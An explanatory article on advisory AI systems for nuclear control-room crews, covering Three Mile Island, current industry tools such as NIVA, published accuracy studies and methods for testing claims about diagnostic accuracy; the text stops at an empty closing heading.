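# Advisory AI for Nuclear Reactor Operators: Accuracy, Uncertainty, Traceable Reasoning and Depth of Review

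## What is an advisory AI in a nuclear control room?

An advisory AI is an artificial intelligence system that gives nuclear reactor operators information, a diagnosis or a recommendation, but cannot itself change the state of the plant. It may sort alarms, name the likely cause of a falling water level, or find the procedure page relevant to a question from the crew. It cannot open a valve, start a pump or shut the reactor down, so an operator must carry out any action it recommends and may decide not to.

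That limit on wiring and permissions does not make the system harmless. A crew that believes a wrong diagnosis may stop a pump the reactor needs. Operators who are used to good warnings may also stop looking for problems when the system gives none, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a rough scale for how much a machine decides, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also uses in *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025). At level 0 there is no AI. At levels 1 and 2, AI assists or augments human decisions. At level 3 the machine decides under human supervision, and at level 4 it decides with no human intervention. Advisory AI is designed for levels 1 and 2, but a crew that approves every recommendation within seconds is working closer to level 3.

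The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 29 September announced an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", and the NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) page explains that the agency is replacing it with "super intelligence", or SI. The two terms cover the same technologies unless a page indicates otherwise, so an "SI-enabled" monitoring system may use only fairly simple statistics.

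### The crew, and who decides

A typical crew at a large American plant has a shift manager, one or more senior reactor operators who direct the work, reactor operators at the panels, and a shift technical advisor. The advisor is an engineer who, in an emergency, stands back and assesses the plant as a whole. The NRC issued *Information Notice No. 95-23* after staffing in several control rooms had fallen below the legal minimum. The notice restates the rule that, except in cold shutdown or refueling, a senior operator must be in the control room at all times and a second licensed person must be at the controls.

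The NRC's licensing rules define a senior operator as someone licensed both to manipulate the controls and to direct other licensed operators. With narrow exceptions, only licensed people may operate a plant's controls. Under Part 53, the NRC's new rule for reactor licensing, a plant may depart from its license conditions in an emergency if public safety needs immediate action and no permitted action would be enough. The text in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires approval from at least a senior operator or a "generally licensed reactor operator", a class of license the rule created, and no software holds either license.

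An advisory AI gives the crew another source of information, in addition to the many alarms, displays and procedures that already guide them. An alarm draws attention to a reading that has crossed a set limit, and a response sheet lists what to check. Displays show pressures, temperatures, water levels and valve positions. For serious upsets, the crew turns to emergency operating procedures. The senior operator reads out a step, a reactor operator checks the instrument and reports the value, and the value determines the next step. Modern procedures start from symptoms such as falling pressure, so that the crew can keep the core cool before anyone knows what has broken. The NRC's *Human Factors* page lists control-room layout, the usefulness of alarms, procedures, communication and training among the influences on how well people do these tasks.

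### The relief-valve lamp at Three Mile Island

The best-known case of operators acting on a misleading indication, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, involved no AI. At 4:00:36 a.m. on 28 March, the pumps feeding water to Unit 2's steam generators stopped. The reactor's cooling water heated up and expanded, and a relief valve opened on top of the pressurizer, the tank that keeps the cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. All of this followed the design. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the control rods dropped and halted the fission. Five seconds later, the pressure had fallen far enough that the relief valve should have closed, but it stuck open.

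A lamp on the control panel showed that the electric power that opened the valve had gone off, which in effect meant that a close signal had been sent. The lamp's circuit did not measure the valve's actual position. The operators concluded that the valve had shut, but the reactor lost cooling water through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons, more than a third of the system's capacity, escaped through the valve and a second line.

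The rising water level in the pressurizer also misled the crew. Their training had taught them to fear filling the system completely, so they cut the emergency injection from about 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. They should have recognized a leak from the falling pressure and steady temperature, but more than 100 alarms had gone off in the early stages, some of the key indicators were on the back of the panel, and the printer logging the alarms was running over two hours behind. Much of the core was left without water and was severely damaged. If the crew had closed a backup valve in the same line or left the injection pumps running, the accident would have been minor.

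Poor training and procedures also contributed, along with the lamp. Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also interfered with the injection, but nobody passed the lesson on to other plants in time. Still, the lamp is a useful example because it illustrates three different questions that are easy to confuse when people ask whether advice is "reliable".

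The lamp was accurate about the power supply but wrong about the valve's position, which is what the crew took it to show. It could only be on or off, so it could not convey doubt. It was also based on a command, when the crew needed a measurement. An operator who had that last fact in view would have had a reason to look for other evidence, such as the temperature of the drain pipe beyond the valve. The NRC later required plants to give operators a direct indication of relief-valve position, which improved the basis of the information as much as its accuracy.

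The same questions apply to an AI's advice, and a good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the others. An AI can reach a correct diagnosis through reasoning that no engineer would accept, or a wrong one through careful inference from sound readings. The technical standard for the second question is calibration, which means agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. When a well-calibrated system gives advice at 90% confidence, that advice is right 90% of the time.

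### An early operator aid

The accident also brought a computer aid into American control rooms. *Safety parameter display systems*, a retrospective from within the NRC, recounts that the agency approved the safety parameter display system for all plants in November 1980 and clarified the requirements in December 1982. The system was meant to help operators determine the plant's safety status quickly and reliably. *A history and overview of the safety parameter display system concept* describes it as a detection aid that gives an integrated overview. It gathered onto one screen a small set of readings on whether fission was under control, whether heat was leaving the core, whether the coolant system was intact, radioactivity levels, and the condition of the containment building.

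The 1982 clarification also limited how far a crew could rely on the display. Plants had to write procedures and train operators for judging safety both with and without it. In return, the display did not have to meet the redundancy and testing standards for safety equipment, though it had to be isolated from that equipment so that a fault in one could not spread to the other. This is a sensible arrangement for an advisory system, provided that crews can manage without the display.

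The evidence that the display helped was thin, even though it was required everywhere. Woods (1983) reports on simulated accidents in which operators used two prototype safety panels made by Westinghouse. The study did not statistically compare crews with and without a panel, partly because the tests had to fit around a retraining program. In another early series of simulations, operators did better with the control panel alone than with a safety display added. That result calls for caution because the control panel was itself a kind of safety display and looked little like the control panels in real plants. Later observations of crews using computerized procedures, better alarms and graphic displays were more favorable.

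An advisory AI's output is also harder to check than the safety display's. An operator can compare a pressure on the display with the pressure on the panel meter in a few seconds, but no meter shows a diagnosis such as "leak through the relief valve, 87% likely".

### Models that read sensors and models that read documents

Two kinds of model are relevant here, and the older kind diagnoses problems from sensor data such as pressures, temperatures, flows and vibrations. Some of these models learn what normal operation looks like and flag departures from it, while others learn the patterns that particular faults produce and name the closest match. The IAEA notes that research on such methods goes back decades, and warns that they can be expected to perform worse the further a situation lies from their training data. A real accident may well be one of these "out-of-distribution" situations,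 because reactors have had so few accidents to learn from. The internal logic of the larger neural networks is also hard to inspect, so testers have to judge them mainly by their results.

The newer family is large language models, which learn from text and generate text. In a plant, developers usually connect one to a library of procedures, manuals and maintenance records. The system searches the library for passages relevant to a question, and the model writes an answer from them. Few organizations can train such a model from scratch, so plants depend on models that others have trained on data the plants cannot fully see.

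Andreas Bye (2026), of the Halden human-technology research project in Norway, argues in *AI and Operational Boundaries* that regulators will have to constrain the two families differently. In Bye's account, engineers can to some extent validate that a sensor model gives the same output for the same input, so they can treat it much like ordinary software. A language model may hallucinate, meaning it produces a fluent but unfounded statement. The distinction is useful, but a repeatable answer can still be wrong, since a diagnostic model that mistakes one leak for another will do so whenever it gets the same input.

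### From the sensor to the plant

Suppose a relief valve sticks open, as one did at Three Mile Island in 1979, but this time the control room has an advisory AI. The AI's advice passes through seven stages before it takes effect, and something can go wrong at each.

| Stage | How an error can enter | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor or document | A sensor drifts, or measures a command in place of a position; a manual is out of date | A second, different sensor; control of document versions |
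| Transfer or search | A reading arrives late; the search finds the procedure for another unit | Time stamps; a visible document number |
| Model | It picks the wrong cause, or adds a step that the procedure does not contain | A separate calculation; abstention, meaning that the system declines to advise on weak evidence |
| Screen | A short label turns "probably" into "is" | Confidence and basis shown beside the advice |
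| Operator | The operator misreads the advice, accepts it too quickly, or dismisses it when it is right | Panel instruments; the emergency procedure; a colleague |
| Action | Someone closes the wrong valve, or the right one too late | Repeating the order aloud; automatic safety systems |
| Plant | The plant does not respond as the advice implied | A crew that watches whether pressure recovers, and reopens the diagnosis if it does not |

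The checks in the right-hand column protect the plant only to the extent that they are independent of the error. If the model drew its conclusion from a faulty pressure sensor and the operator confirms it by looking at the same sensor, the crew has counted one piece of evidence twice. Automatic safety systems may not prevent harm either, because operators can override them. At Three Mile Island, the emergency injection started automatically and the operators throttled it. Missed faults are even harder to catch, because when the model overlooks a leak, the operator has no advice to check.

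### Inside and outside the control loop

Bye proposes classifying AI systems in a nuclear plant by whether they are inside the control loop, which contains all the functions that directly influence the state of the plant in real time. The innermost layer of the loop is simple automation, such as a controller that holds the water in a tank at a set level. The next layer is the automatic systems that shut the plant down when something goes wrong. The full loop also includes the control room and its operators, so a system that advises them during operation is inside the loop even if it can't operate any valves itself.

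Tools for maintenance planning, design work and the review of past events are outside the loop. Their users are mostly engineers, who have time to check an answer before anyone acts on it. Language models have been readily adopted for searching event reports, a use that one person quoted by Bye likened to "search on steroids".

A tool can move from offline use to advising inside the loop without any change to its code. An engineer who asks how often a type of pump has failed, in order to plan next year's maintenance, is working offline. An operator may put nearly the same question to the same tool while such a pump is vibrating and the crew is deciding whether to keep it running, and the answer then guides a live decision. Bye holds that the tool should then be treated like any other advisory system inside the loop, and extends the point to remote expert centers whose staff can act on the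 process directly. The boundary therefore depends on who uses the output and for what. It is easy to state but rather hard to enforce, because operators who can open a tool in the control room can gradually start using it for live decisions.

Bye is perhaps too relaxed about tools used outside the control room, suggesting that the offline search of event reports raises no regulatory concerns because it only makes the results more useful. But Bye also points out that maintenance mistakes can leave hidden faults that surface much later, during operation. A search that misses the one relevant event could contribute to such a fault, though engineers would have had time to notice.

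Bye wants safety analysts to keep asking the NRC's three standard questions, whatever the technology: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) answers them for a whole plant by combining equipment failures and human errors into accident sequences and calculating how often those sequences would do harm. Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the part of a PRA that identifies the errors people could make and estimates the probability of each, called a human error probability (HEP). An HEP of 0.01 means one expected failure for every hundred times a crew faces the task in the given situation.

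An advisory AI operates no equipment, so it affects such a calculation largely through the HEPs. Bye expects existing methods to work for such systems, since most modern ones start from the human's role and treat the technology as part of the setting. The setting can matter more than the difficulty of the task. For example, closing the backup valve at Three Mile Island was easy, but an analyst would have had to estimate how likely a crew looking at that lamp was to see any reason to close it.

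## What do current systems tell plant staff, and how often are they right?

In 2026, staff at American nuclear plants use AI mainly to search documents. Tools that would diagnose faults for control-room crews are still at the planning, trial or laboratory stage. Most published accuracy figures come from laboratory work, so there is the least public evidence about how accurate the most widely used tools are.

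### NIVA, the industry's shared assistant

The Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) became available across the US nuclear fleet in August 2026. Atomic Canyon, a California startup, developed it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which evaluates plants for the companies that run them; the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for those companies; and the Nuclear Energy Institute, their trade association. Austin (2026), in *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, lists INPO as the sponsor, EPRI as the project manager, and Constellation, the largest US nuclear operator, among the technical contributors. The three industry bodies chose Atomic Canyon through a competitive solicitation, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). The Nuclear Energy Institute (2025) had earlier presented the project to the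 NRC as the "Nuclear Industry Large Language Model", with the first tests due at the end of that year.

NIVA launched with two assistants. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes a Knowledge Assistant that answers plain-language questions from NRC guides, INPO standards, EPRI technical reports and Nuclear Energy Institute guidance. An Operating Experience Assistant searches reports of past events by meaning as well as by keyword, so a question about a "stuck" valve might turn up a report that calls it "seized". Atomic Canyon trained the underlying search models on more than 53 million pages of NRC material. According to NEI Magazine, a trade publication with no connection to the institute, the answers include in-text citations that staff can check.

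Atomic Canyon, the vendor, says that NIVA moves AI in the industry "from pilot testing into everyday operational use". Its best-known customer, Constellation, which runs 21 reactors at 12 plants and took part in the six-month pilot, says only that it is "exploring" how such tools can help employees find and apply what the industry already knows. Uptake does seem broad. *IEEE Spectrum*'s October report, quoted at length in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), says that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had been offered AI tools this year and that most had accepted.

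According to the same report, the language models from Atomic Canyon and Nuclearn, another startup, "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". That describes how plants use the tools now and is not a ban. Neither Austin's slides nor the launch coverage contains a rule for or against opening NIVA in a control room.

None of these accounts gives an error rate for NIVA either. Austin's slides on the pilot include a notice that every screenshot shows "unverified output". NEI Magazine says earlier work at California's Diablo Canyon plant proved the AI could handle nuclear jargon without dangerous errors or hallucinations, but it doesn't describe a test or give the number of questions or mistakes. The citations should help a careful reader catch an invented claim, but they don't help when the search misses a relevant report.

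A third assistant, for troubleshooting, would bring NIVA much closer to live decisions. EPRI, which leads work on this module, describes it as AI-assisted diagnosis and resolution of problems (EPRI, 2026). Austin's schedule in March put the module in the second quarter of 2026, but in August it was still in development, with a pilot planned for later in the year. According to NEI Magazine, it should suggest likely points of equipment failure and walk "plant operators" through problems step by step, but the same article also says that engineers would check the citations before anyone touches the equipment. Whether operators or engineers use the tool matters a lot, because a crew that consulted it during operation would bring it inside Bye's control loop.

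### Other tools in use or on the way

Several plants have their own document tools. According to the American Nuclear Society's *PG&E launches AI solution at Diablo Canyon*, the plant announced a tool from Atomic Canyon in November 2024 that was meant to cut searches from hours to seconds. The society's *AI at work* describes assistants that Southern Nuclear has built on Microsoft's Copilot for its maintenance planners, engineers and technicians. NuScale, a reactor developer, is adopting Nuclearn's software, and NEI Magazine reports cuts of up to 80% in the time staff spend searching. These figures measure speed, not how often the tools find the right procedure.

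Some tools that analyze plant data are also in service. Blue Wave AI Labs makes software that forecasts how close the fuel in a boiling water reactor will come to its thermal limits, the most heat it may safely produce. American Nuclear Society's *Blue Wave recognized with IAEA innovation award* reports that Constellation and Southern Nuclear shared the 2025 prize for this work. Blue Wave had earlier deployed tools at two Constellation plants, and Cipher News' *Nuclear AI* cites the Energy Department's estimate that they save millions of dollars per reactor per year. Such forecasts can influence how a plant runs its core, but they do not diagnose a fault while the crew is responding to it.

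Most tools for advising operators themselves are not yet available. In October 2026, Nuclearn and the simulator maker GSE Solutions announced that they would work together, and Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* lists "AI-assisted operator decision support" among the things Nuclearn plans to build. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* reports that engineers at Argonne National Laboratory have joined a diagnostic program called PRO-AID to a language model that explains faults in plain words. Argonne's Vilim, quoted in Federal News Network's *Powering the future*, expects remote diagnostics to serve centers that monitor several plants at once, while each site keeps a staffed control room.

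### Pump faults in a simulator

The most detailed public test of a sensor-based system comes from the NRC's research staff. In *Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring*, Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues (2025) built two neural networks to monitor the two recirculation pumps of a boiling water reactor, which drive water through the core. All their data came from a full-scope training simulator. The networks' seven inputs were the reactor power and, for each pump, the flow rate and the pressures at the upper and lower seals. The test covered six faults, three for each pump: a runaway pump, a failed upper seal and a failed lower seal.

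The first network, the detector, learned only from about four hours of normal running at full power. It takes a window of several seconds of readings, compresses them into a smaller set of numbers, and then tries to rebuild the original readings from those numbers. A network trained this way rebuilds normal data fairly well and unfamiliar data badly. The mean squared error between the readings xᵢ and the rebuilt values x̂ᵢ therefore serves as a measure of abnormality:

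MSE = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

When the error crosses a threshold, the detector raises an alarm and passes the data to the second network, the classifier. The classifier learned from short simulated runs of each fault, at 500 severities from 0.1% to 50%. It gives each of the six faults a score, and the fault with the highest score becomes the diagnosis. It has no label for "normal" or "none of these", so it will name a pump fault whatever data it receives.

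In the final test, Villarreal and colleagues ran 27 hour-long simulations with faults of various sizes. The detector caught the fault in all 27 and the classifier named all 27 correctly. Detection took 7.4 seconds on average, and the 95th percentile was 42.5 seconds. (They measured this as the absolute gap between the fault and the alarm, so an alarm a few seconds before the fault would also have counted as a quick detection.)

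This result is good, but the test was easy. Every severity in the 27 runs was also on the list used to make the classifier's training data. The simulator gives clean, repeatable readings, while real sensors are noisy. Each fault also began instantly, though real faults often develop slowly. The test was also small, and a detector that missed one fault in ten would still have about a 6% chance of catching all 27.

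The evidence on false alarms is weaker. The team first set the alarm threshold at the detector's largest error on the normal training data, but random variation in normal operation could still trigger an alarm. They then doubled the threshold, which makes small faults harder to detect, and reported no false-alarm rate for the new setting. Based on the listed start times, the 27 runs contained about eight and a half hours of normal operation before the faults began. A detector that gave one false alarm a day, which a crew would soon find tiresome, would probably have given none in that time.

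Villarreal and colleagues also tested the system on a fault it had not been designed around, a leaking heat exchanger tube. The detector could not tell the leak from normal operation, so a crew relying on it would have seen no alarm. When the team retrained the classifier with the leak as a seventh fault, its performance fell, and the change also affected how it learned the original six. They attributed this to their choice of seven readings, which did not capture the leak's effects. If so, the system needed a different measurement, and more training on the same readings would not have helped.

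### A language model sits the operators' fundamentals exam

The closest thing to a recognized standard for language models is the exam that human operators had to pass. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026) used the Generic Fundamentals Examination, a multiple-choice test of components, reactor theory and thermodynamics that the NRC last gave in September 2021. The study included every exam from the March sittings of 2015 to 2021, seven for pressurized water reactors and seven for boiling water reactors. Each exam had 50 questions with four options, which left 697 questions after three were deleted. The pass mark was 80%, with no rounding up.

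They tested only one model, Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, which can read both images and text. They chose it because its weights are open and it runs on one workstation without a network connection. Many plants are not allowed to send their documents to an outside company's servers. The results therefore provide little evidence about the largest commercial models, which would probably do better.

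Hwang and colleagues tested the model on the exam papers in eight configurations. In some it answered unaided, and in others a search program first gave it the four most relevant passages from the Energy Department's training handbooks. The program had split the handbooks either into overlapping blocks of fixed length or at their section headings. Hwang and colleagues also fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on 3,577 other NRC questions for which a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, had written out the reasoning behind the correct answer. In two configurations, this training included retrieved passages.

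| Training | Handbook passages | All questions | Text only | With a figure | Papers passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 51.9% | 47.2% | 71.3% | 0 of 14 |
| Original model | Fixed length | 62.3% | 62.2% | 62.5% | 0 of 14 |
| Original model | By section | 64.6% | 62.9% | 71.3% | 0 of 14 |
| Fine-tuned | None | 75.6% | 78.1% | 65.4% | 4 of 14 |
| Fine-tuned | Fixed length | 79.8% | 82.5% | 68.4% | 8 of 14 |
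| Fine-tuned | By section | 77.6% | 79.7% | 69.1% | 5 of 14 |
| Fine-tuned with passages | Fixed length | 77.5% | 79.5% | 69.1% | 5 of 14 |
| Fine-tuned with passages | By section | 75.5% | 78.8% | 61.8% | 4 of 14 |

Fine-tuning accounted for most of the improvement, and the handbook passages added a few more points. The best configuration scored almost exactly at the 80% pass mark, with a 95% confidence interval from 76.6% to 82.6%. A model whose true accuracy was exactly 80% would pass a 50-question paper about 58% of the time, so eight passes in fourteen is roughly the expected result. Hwang and colleagues therefore do not claim that the model passes the exam.

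In any such test, the model may have seen the questions before. The team removed training questions whose text matched an exam question, but reworded versions could have remained. They then removed all 93 exam questions that closely resembled anything in the training set. The best configuration's accuracy barely changed, at 79.8%, and it passed nine papers instead of eight. Reworded duplicates in the training set therefore do not explain the score.

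After fine-tuning, the best configuration answered 82.5% of the text-only questions correctly but only 68.4% of the 136 with a diagram or graph, slightly worse than the original model did unaided. The training had adjusted only the language part of the model, and the model received the handbook passages as text without their figures. Questions about components rely on figures most often, so the subject may explain some of the gap. The gap is still worrying for a plant assistant because much of what operators consult is piping diagrams and trend plots.

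The fine-tuned models also did badly on the March 2015 exam paper for boiling water reactors. The best configuration scored 68%, about 11 points below its average for that reactor type, while the original model scored less than 4 points below its own average. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the training questions did not cover some of that paper's material, and warn that a deployed assistant would sound just as confident when answering questions on material it had not been trained on. Both points are plausible, but the evidence is thin because a score on 50 questions has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, and the team did not measure the model's confidence.

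Even a comfortable pass would be weak evidence that a system can advise a crew during live operation. The exam covers general engineering and leaves out the plant's own systems, operating limits and emergency procedures, which is why human candidates also had to take a site-specific written paper and an operating test. Each question gives all the facts needed and four possible answers, one of which is correct. In a real upset, readings change by the minute and may contradict each other, and the crew may not have thought of the right answer. The scoring gives full marks for a correct answer even if the reasoning behind it is bad. It also rewards guessing, because a blank earns nothing and a random choice is right a quarter of the time, whereas an advisory system in a control room should often decline to answer.

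### GPT-4o on a test rig

An early trial at Texas A&M University came closer to the operator's job. Lim, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors*, connected OpenAI's GPT-4o to a laboratory rig with three fluid loops. Four electric heaters with a combined maximum of 15.7 kW replace the reactor core, and a motorized rod replaces a control rod. A digital twin, which is a computer model of the rig, predicts how the rig will respond to a change. GPT-4o received the current sensor readings, the twin's predictions, the rig's temperature limits and an operator's question, and replied in plain English on a dashboard.

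In the test scenario, the rig was idle and the operator wanted 1.89 kW of electric power (an estimate, since the rig generates no electricity). GPT-4o was asked to analyze the present state, give a forecast, and identify any safety concerns. It recommended moving the rod from fully inserted to about 66%, and predicted that this would raise the heating power to about 5.33 kW. It also advised making the change gradually and keeping the heaters below 200°C and the loops below 80°C.

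This is sensible advice, but Lim and colleagues print only one question and answer, with no number of runs and no score, so we can't tell how often the system is right. They also attribute details to the model that are not in the printed answer, such as moving the rod in 5% steps with 30-second holds and pausing at 80%. They report that it correctly flagged impossible readings such as negative flow rates, but not how many they tried.

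In the printed answer, GPT-4o also misinterpreted the "expected" values in the prompt. These were the twin's forecast for after the power increase, but GPT-4o compared the idle rig with them as if they were its expected current readings. It concluded that the low temperatures pointed to "insufficient heat generation" and inadequate heat transfer to the second loop. Nothing was wrong with the heat transfer, because the rig was switched off. The mistake is harmless on a test rig, but a plant operator who believed a similar answer might look for a fault that did not exist.

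GPT-4o also repeated an error that it had no means of detecting. The twin had estimated the heating power needed at 5.33 kW, which was 6.6% above the correct value of 5.00 kW, and GPT-4o used that estimate in its advice. The heaters had plenty of margin, and nothing would have overheated. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and developers have since produced far more capable models that might well avoid the confusion between present and future. A better model would still pass on the twin's mistake unless it had an independent way to check it. The exam study used a newer model, but only to answer fixed questions, not to monitor a plant.

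### Which results bear on operator advice

| Study | Task | Source of data | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villarreal and colleagues | Detect and name pump faults | Training simulator at full power | Faults caught and named; delay | 27 of 27, in 7.4 seconds on average; missed a tube leak |
| Hwang and colleagues | Answer general engineering questions | 697 past exam questions | Share correct; papers passed | 79.8% and 8 of 14 at best |
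| Lim and colleagues | Explain the rig's state and advise on raising power | Laboratory rig and its digital twin | No score | One printed exchange |

These systems should not be ranked by their percentages, because their tests were too different. The pump classifier chose among six faults that were all in its training data, while the exam questions covered three subjects and were mostly new to the model. A plant that installed both could easily find the model that took the exam more dependable on an unfamiliar problem, despite its lower score.

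The pump study comes closest to what a crew would need because it used changing sensor readings and measured how quickly the warning came. Its perfect score supports using such a system only to watch for a known list of sudden faults at full power. The missed leak better indicates what might happen outside that list. The exam result applies mainly to tools like NIVA, which staff consult for reference and have time to check. Because about one answer in five was wrong, staff would have to check the answers routinely.

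No operator acted on the output in any of the three studies. A crew might have caught GPT-4o's misreading at once or spent ten minutes on it, and an accuracy score for the model alone does not show which would have happened.

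## How could a developer show that the advice is accurate enough?

A claim about accuracy has to be specific enough that evidence could prove it false. "The assistant is 94% accurate" doesn't specify the question, the state of the plant, who would use the answer or how soon they needed it. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultants Adelard wrote for the UK's nuclear regulator, adds that an AI component will fail any requirement to be right every time. A developer should instead specify the range of inputs on which the system has to work and the acceptable level of performance across that range, which may differ between types of error.

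A developer could make a testable claim about a specific fault, such as a leak in the thermal barrier of a reactor coolant pump. These pumps drive water through a pressurized water reactor, and each has a thermal barrier, a small heat exchanger that keeps the reactor's heat away from the pump's bearings. If the barrier leaks, reactor water gets into a separate cooling-water system. The developer might claim that, with the reactor between 50% and 100% power, the advisory system will warn the reactor operator of any thermal-barrier leak above 2 gallons a minute within five minutes, name the right pump, and give the size of the leak to within 1 gallon a minute. These numbers are only illustrative, but Godbole, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Considerations in the Application of Advanced Condition Monitoring for Inservice Testing*, trained a neural network to estimate this leak from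 simulated plant readings, in a project for the NRC.

### Five kinds of error

| Error | In the leak example | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis | The system blames a failed shaft seal | How often it names the wrong fault, and which one |
| Omission | The leak grows and no message appears | Share of leaks missed, by size |
| Late advice | The warning comes after ten minutes | The whole spread of delays, including the slowest |
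| Wrong number | It reports a leak of 3 gallons a minute as 1 | The error in gallons a minute, by size of leak |
| Conflict with procedure | It advises leaving a line open that the procedure tells the crew to isolate | How often it adds, drops or contradicts a step |

A false alarm is a wrong diagnosis of a healthy plant, and it needs a count of its own.

One average score can hide any of these. If 6% of the cases in a test set contain a leak, a program that always reports "no leak" scores 94%.

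The leak study's main score was R², the share of the variation in leak size that the model accounts for. The networks trained on leaks of up to 50 gallons a minute scored between 0.9993 and 0.9998, which looks close to perfect. But R² compares the errors with the spread of leak sizes, which was so wide in this test that a model off by a gallon a minute every time would still have scored about 0.99. With fuel in the middle of its life, the network followed small leaks well up to about 1 gallon a minute and then became less accurate. Near the end of the fuel's life, this happened at about 3 gallons a minute. These errors matter because an early warning is meant to catch small leaks. Godbole and colleagues report them, and also trained separate networks for leaks below 5 gallons a minute, which were off by only about 0.02 gallons a minute on average.

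The result can also depend on how "late" is defined. Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017), in *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System*, tested conventional software that shuts down a test reactor in Idaho when something goes wrong in one of its experimental loops. In 10,000 simulated accidents, 45 shutdown signals came later than the team's time limit and 16 came too early. The team traced these to small inaccuracies in the electronics that carried the signals, and counted no failures. This explanation is plausible, since correcting the inputs removed every anomaly. Counting the 45 late signals as failures, however, would have given a failure rate of 0.45%, which is 45 times the system's goal of 1 in 10,000. The developer of an advisory AI should set such rules before anyone sees the results.

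### Building the test set

The test cases must be new to the model. This is hard to arrange because sensor readings come in long runs, and two readings a second apart are nearly the same. The leak data came from nine simulator runs, one for each combination of three power levels and three stages in the life of the fuel. Godbole and colleagues pooled the three runs from each stage and set aside 30% of the readings as a test set, which they describe as completely independent. The network had not seen those readings, but it must have trained on others from the same runs, because the test set covers all three power levels and each stage had only one run at each level. Training on some runs and testing only on the others would have been a harder test.

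The nine runs also followed the same timetable, with ten minutes of no leak, ten minutes of steady growth, ten minutes at a constant rate, and so on. In some results, the network's estimate began to rise before the simulated leak did. Godbole and colleagues suggest that the network may have detected a precursor, but a physical precursor seems unlikely because they had programmed the leak to grow on schedule. One input was the level in a cooling-water system tank that fills slowly as a leak continues, and the network may have used that level to track elapsed time. New runs in which leaks start at random times would show whether the network had learned to estimate the leak itself or was relying on the timetable.

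**Coverage.** Developers tend to test the faults they have thought of. Chu and colleagues avoided this by taking their cases from the reactor's PRA. They started with the 200 leading combinations of failures that would call for a shutdown and drew 10,000 cases from them in proportion to how often each should occur. They also varied the details at random; for example, a valve could take from 15 to 45 seconds to close. A physics code then calculated the pressures, temperatures and flows that the sensors would show. However, every case began from the same steady state at full power. If crews will also use an advisory AI during startup or refueling, its developer needs to test cases from those conditions or exclude them from the accuracy claim.

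Drawing cases by frequency gives a fair estimate of how often the system will be wrong in service, but it produces few of the rare and dangerous ones. Adelard suggests adding extra examples of inputs on which a failure would be especially hazardous. A developer can do both by testing each class of case separately and then weighting the results:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Here pᵢ is the error rate in class i, and wᵢ is the share of all cases in service that belong to that class. The separate rates still matter, because a class that makes up one case in 10,000 barely changes the total even if the system fails on it every time.

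**Simultaneous faults.** Twenty single faults make 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, so nobody can test every combination. A PRA helps developers choose which ones to test. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework for Identification of Non-Stationary Concurrent False Data* (2025), a study of falsified signals at the small research reactor PUR-1, used separate test sets with one, two and five false signals. Separate sets can show whether performance drops as more signals are falsified.

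**Failed sensors.** A sensor can stick, drift, stop reporting or report late, and each fault needs its own test cases. Godbole and colleagues added random errors to every input at once, with a standard deviation of 10%, which is more than real sensors usually show. The estimates for small leaks were still within about 0.03 gallons a minute of the truth on average. However, the team averaged 200 noisy predictions for each reading, which largely cancels random errors but would not cancel the error from a flow meter stuck at yesterday's value.

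Serious faults are rare, so most of the cases have to come from a simulator. Adelard warns that even detailed simulators simplify the plant, and that nobody can predict well how small differences in the data will change a trained model. The consultants would use simulated data to fill gaps in real data, but doubt that anyone could have much confidence in a model trained only on simulated data.

Checks on the simulator itself provide only limited evidence that the advice is accurate. *OperAItor* (2026), a study of an AI agent for chemical plants, used a simulator with automated physics and software checks, which were part of a suite of 178 tests. Cutting the simulator's time step to a quarter changed the temperatures by only about 0.001 K. The study treats this as evidence of numerical consistency, which does not establish that the simulator behaves like an industrial plant.

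Plant data, even from uneventful months, can at least show how the system handles real noise and how often it raises false alarms. The platform described in *iFAN Ecosystem* (2026) replays identical scenarios on a nuclear plant simulator so that developers can compare models fairly. It later feeds plant data back into training. After training on plant data, the developer needs fresh data for the next test.

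**Repeated and reworded questions.** A language model's wording is usually partly random, so an operator who asks the same question twice may get two different answers. A developer should ask each test question several times, then reword it the way a tired or hurried operator might, with abbreviations, a misspelled valve name or an irrelevant detail. The substance of the answer should stay the same unless the rewording changes what the correct answer is, for instance when "Unit 1" becomes "Unit 2" and a different procedure applies.

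The developer should then count how many questions the model gets right in every wording, rather than scoring each wording separately. Suppose a model gets 94% of all answers right on a test that includes five wordings of each question. If the errors always fall on the same questions, the model gets all five wordings right for 94% of the questions. If the errors fall at random, that figure is only about 73%, and whether an operator gets good advice depends partly on how they happen to phrase the question. Grading is also slow, because a person usually has to read each answer.

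### How many tests are enough?

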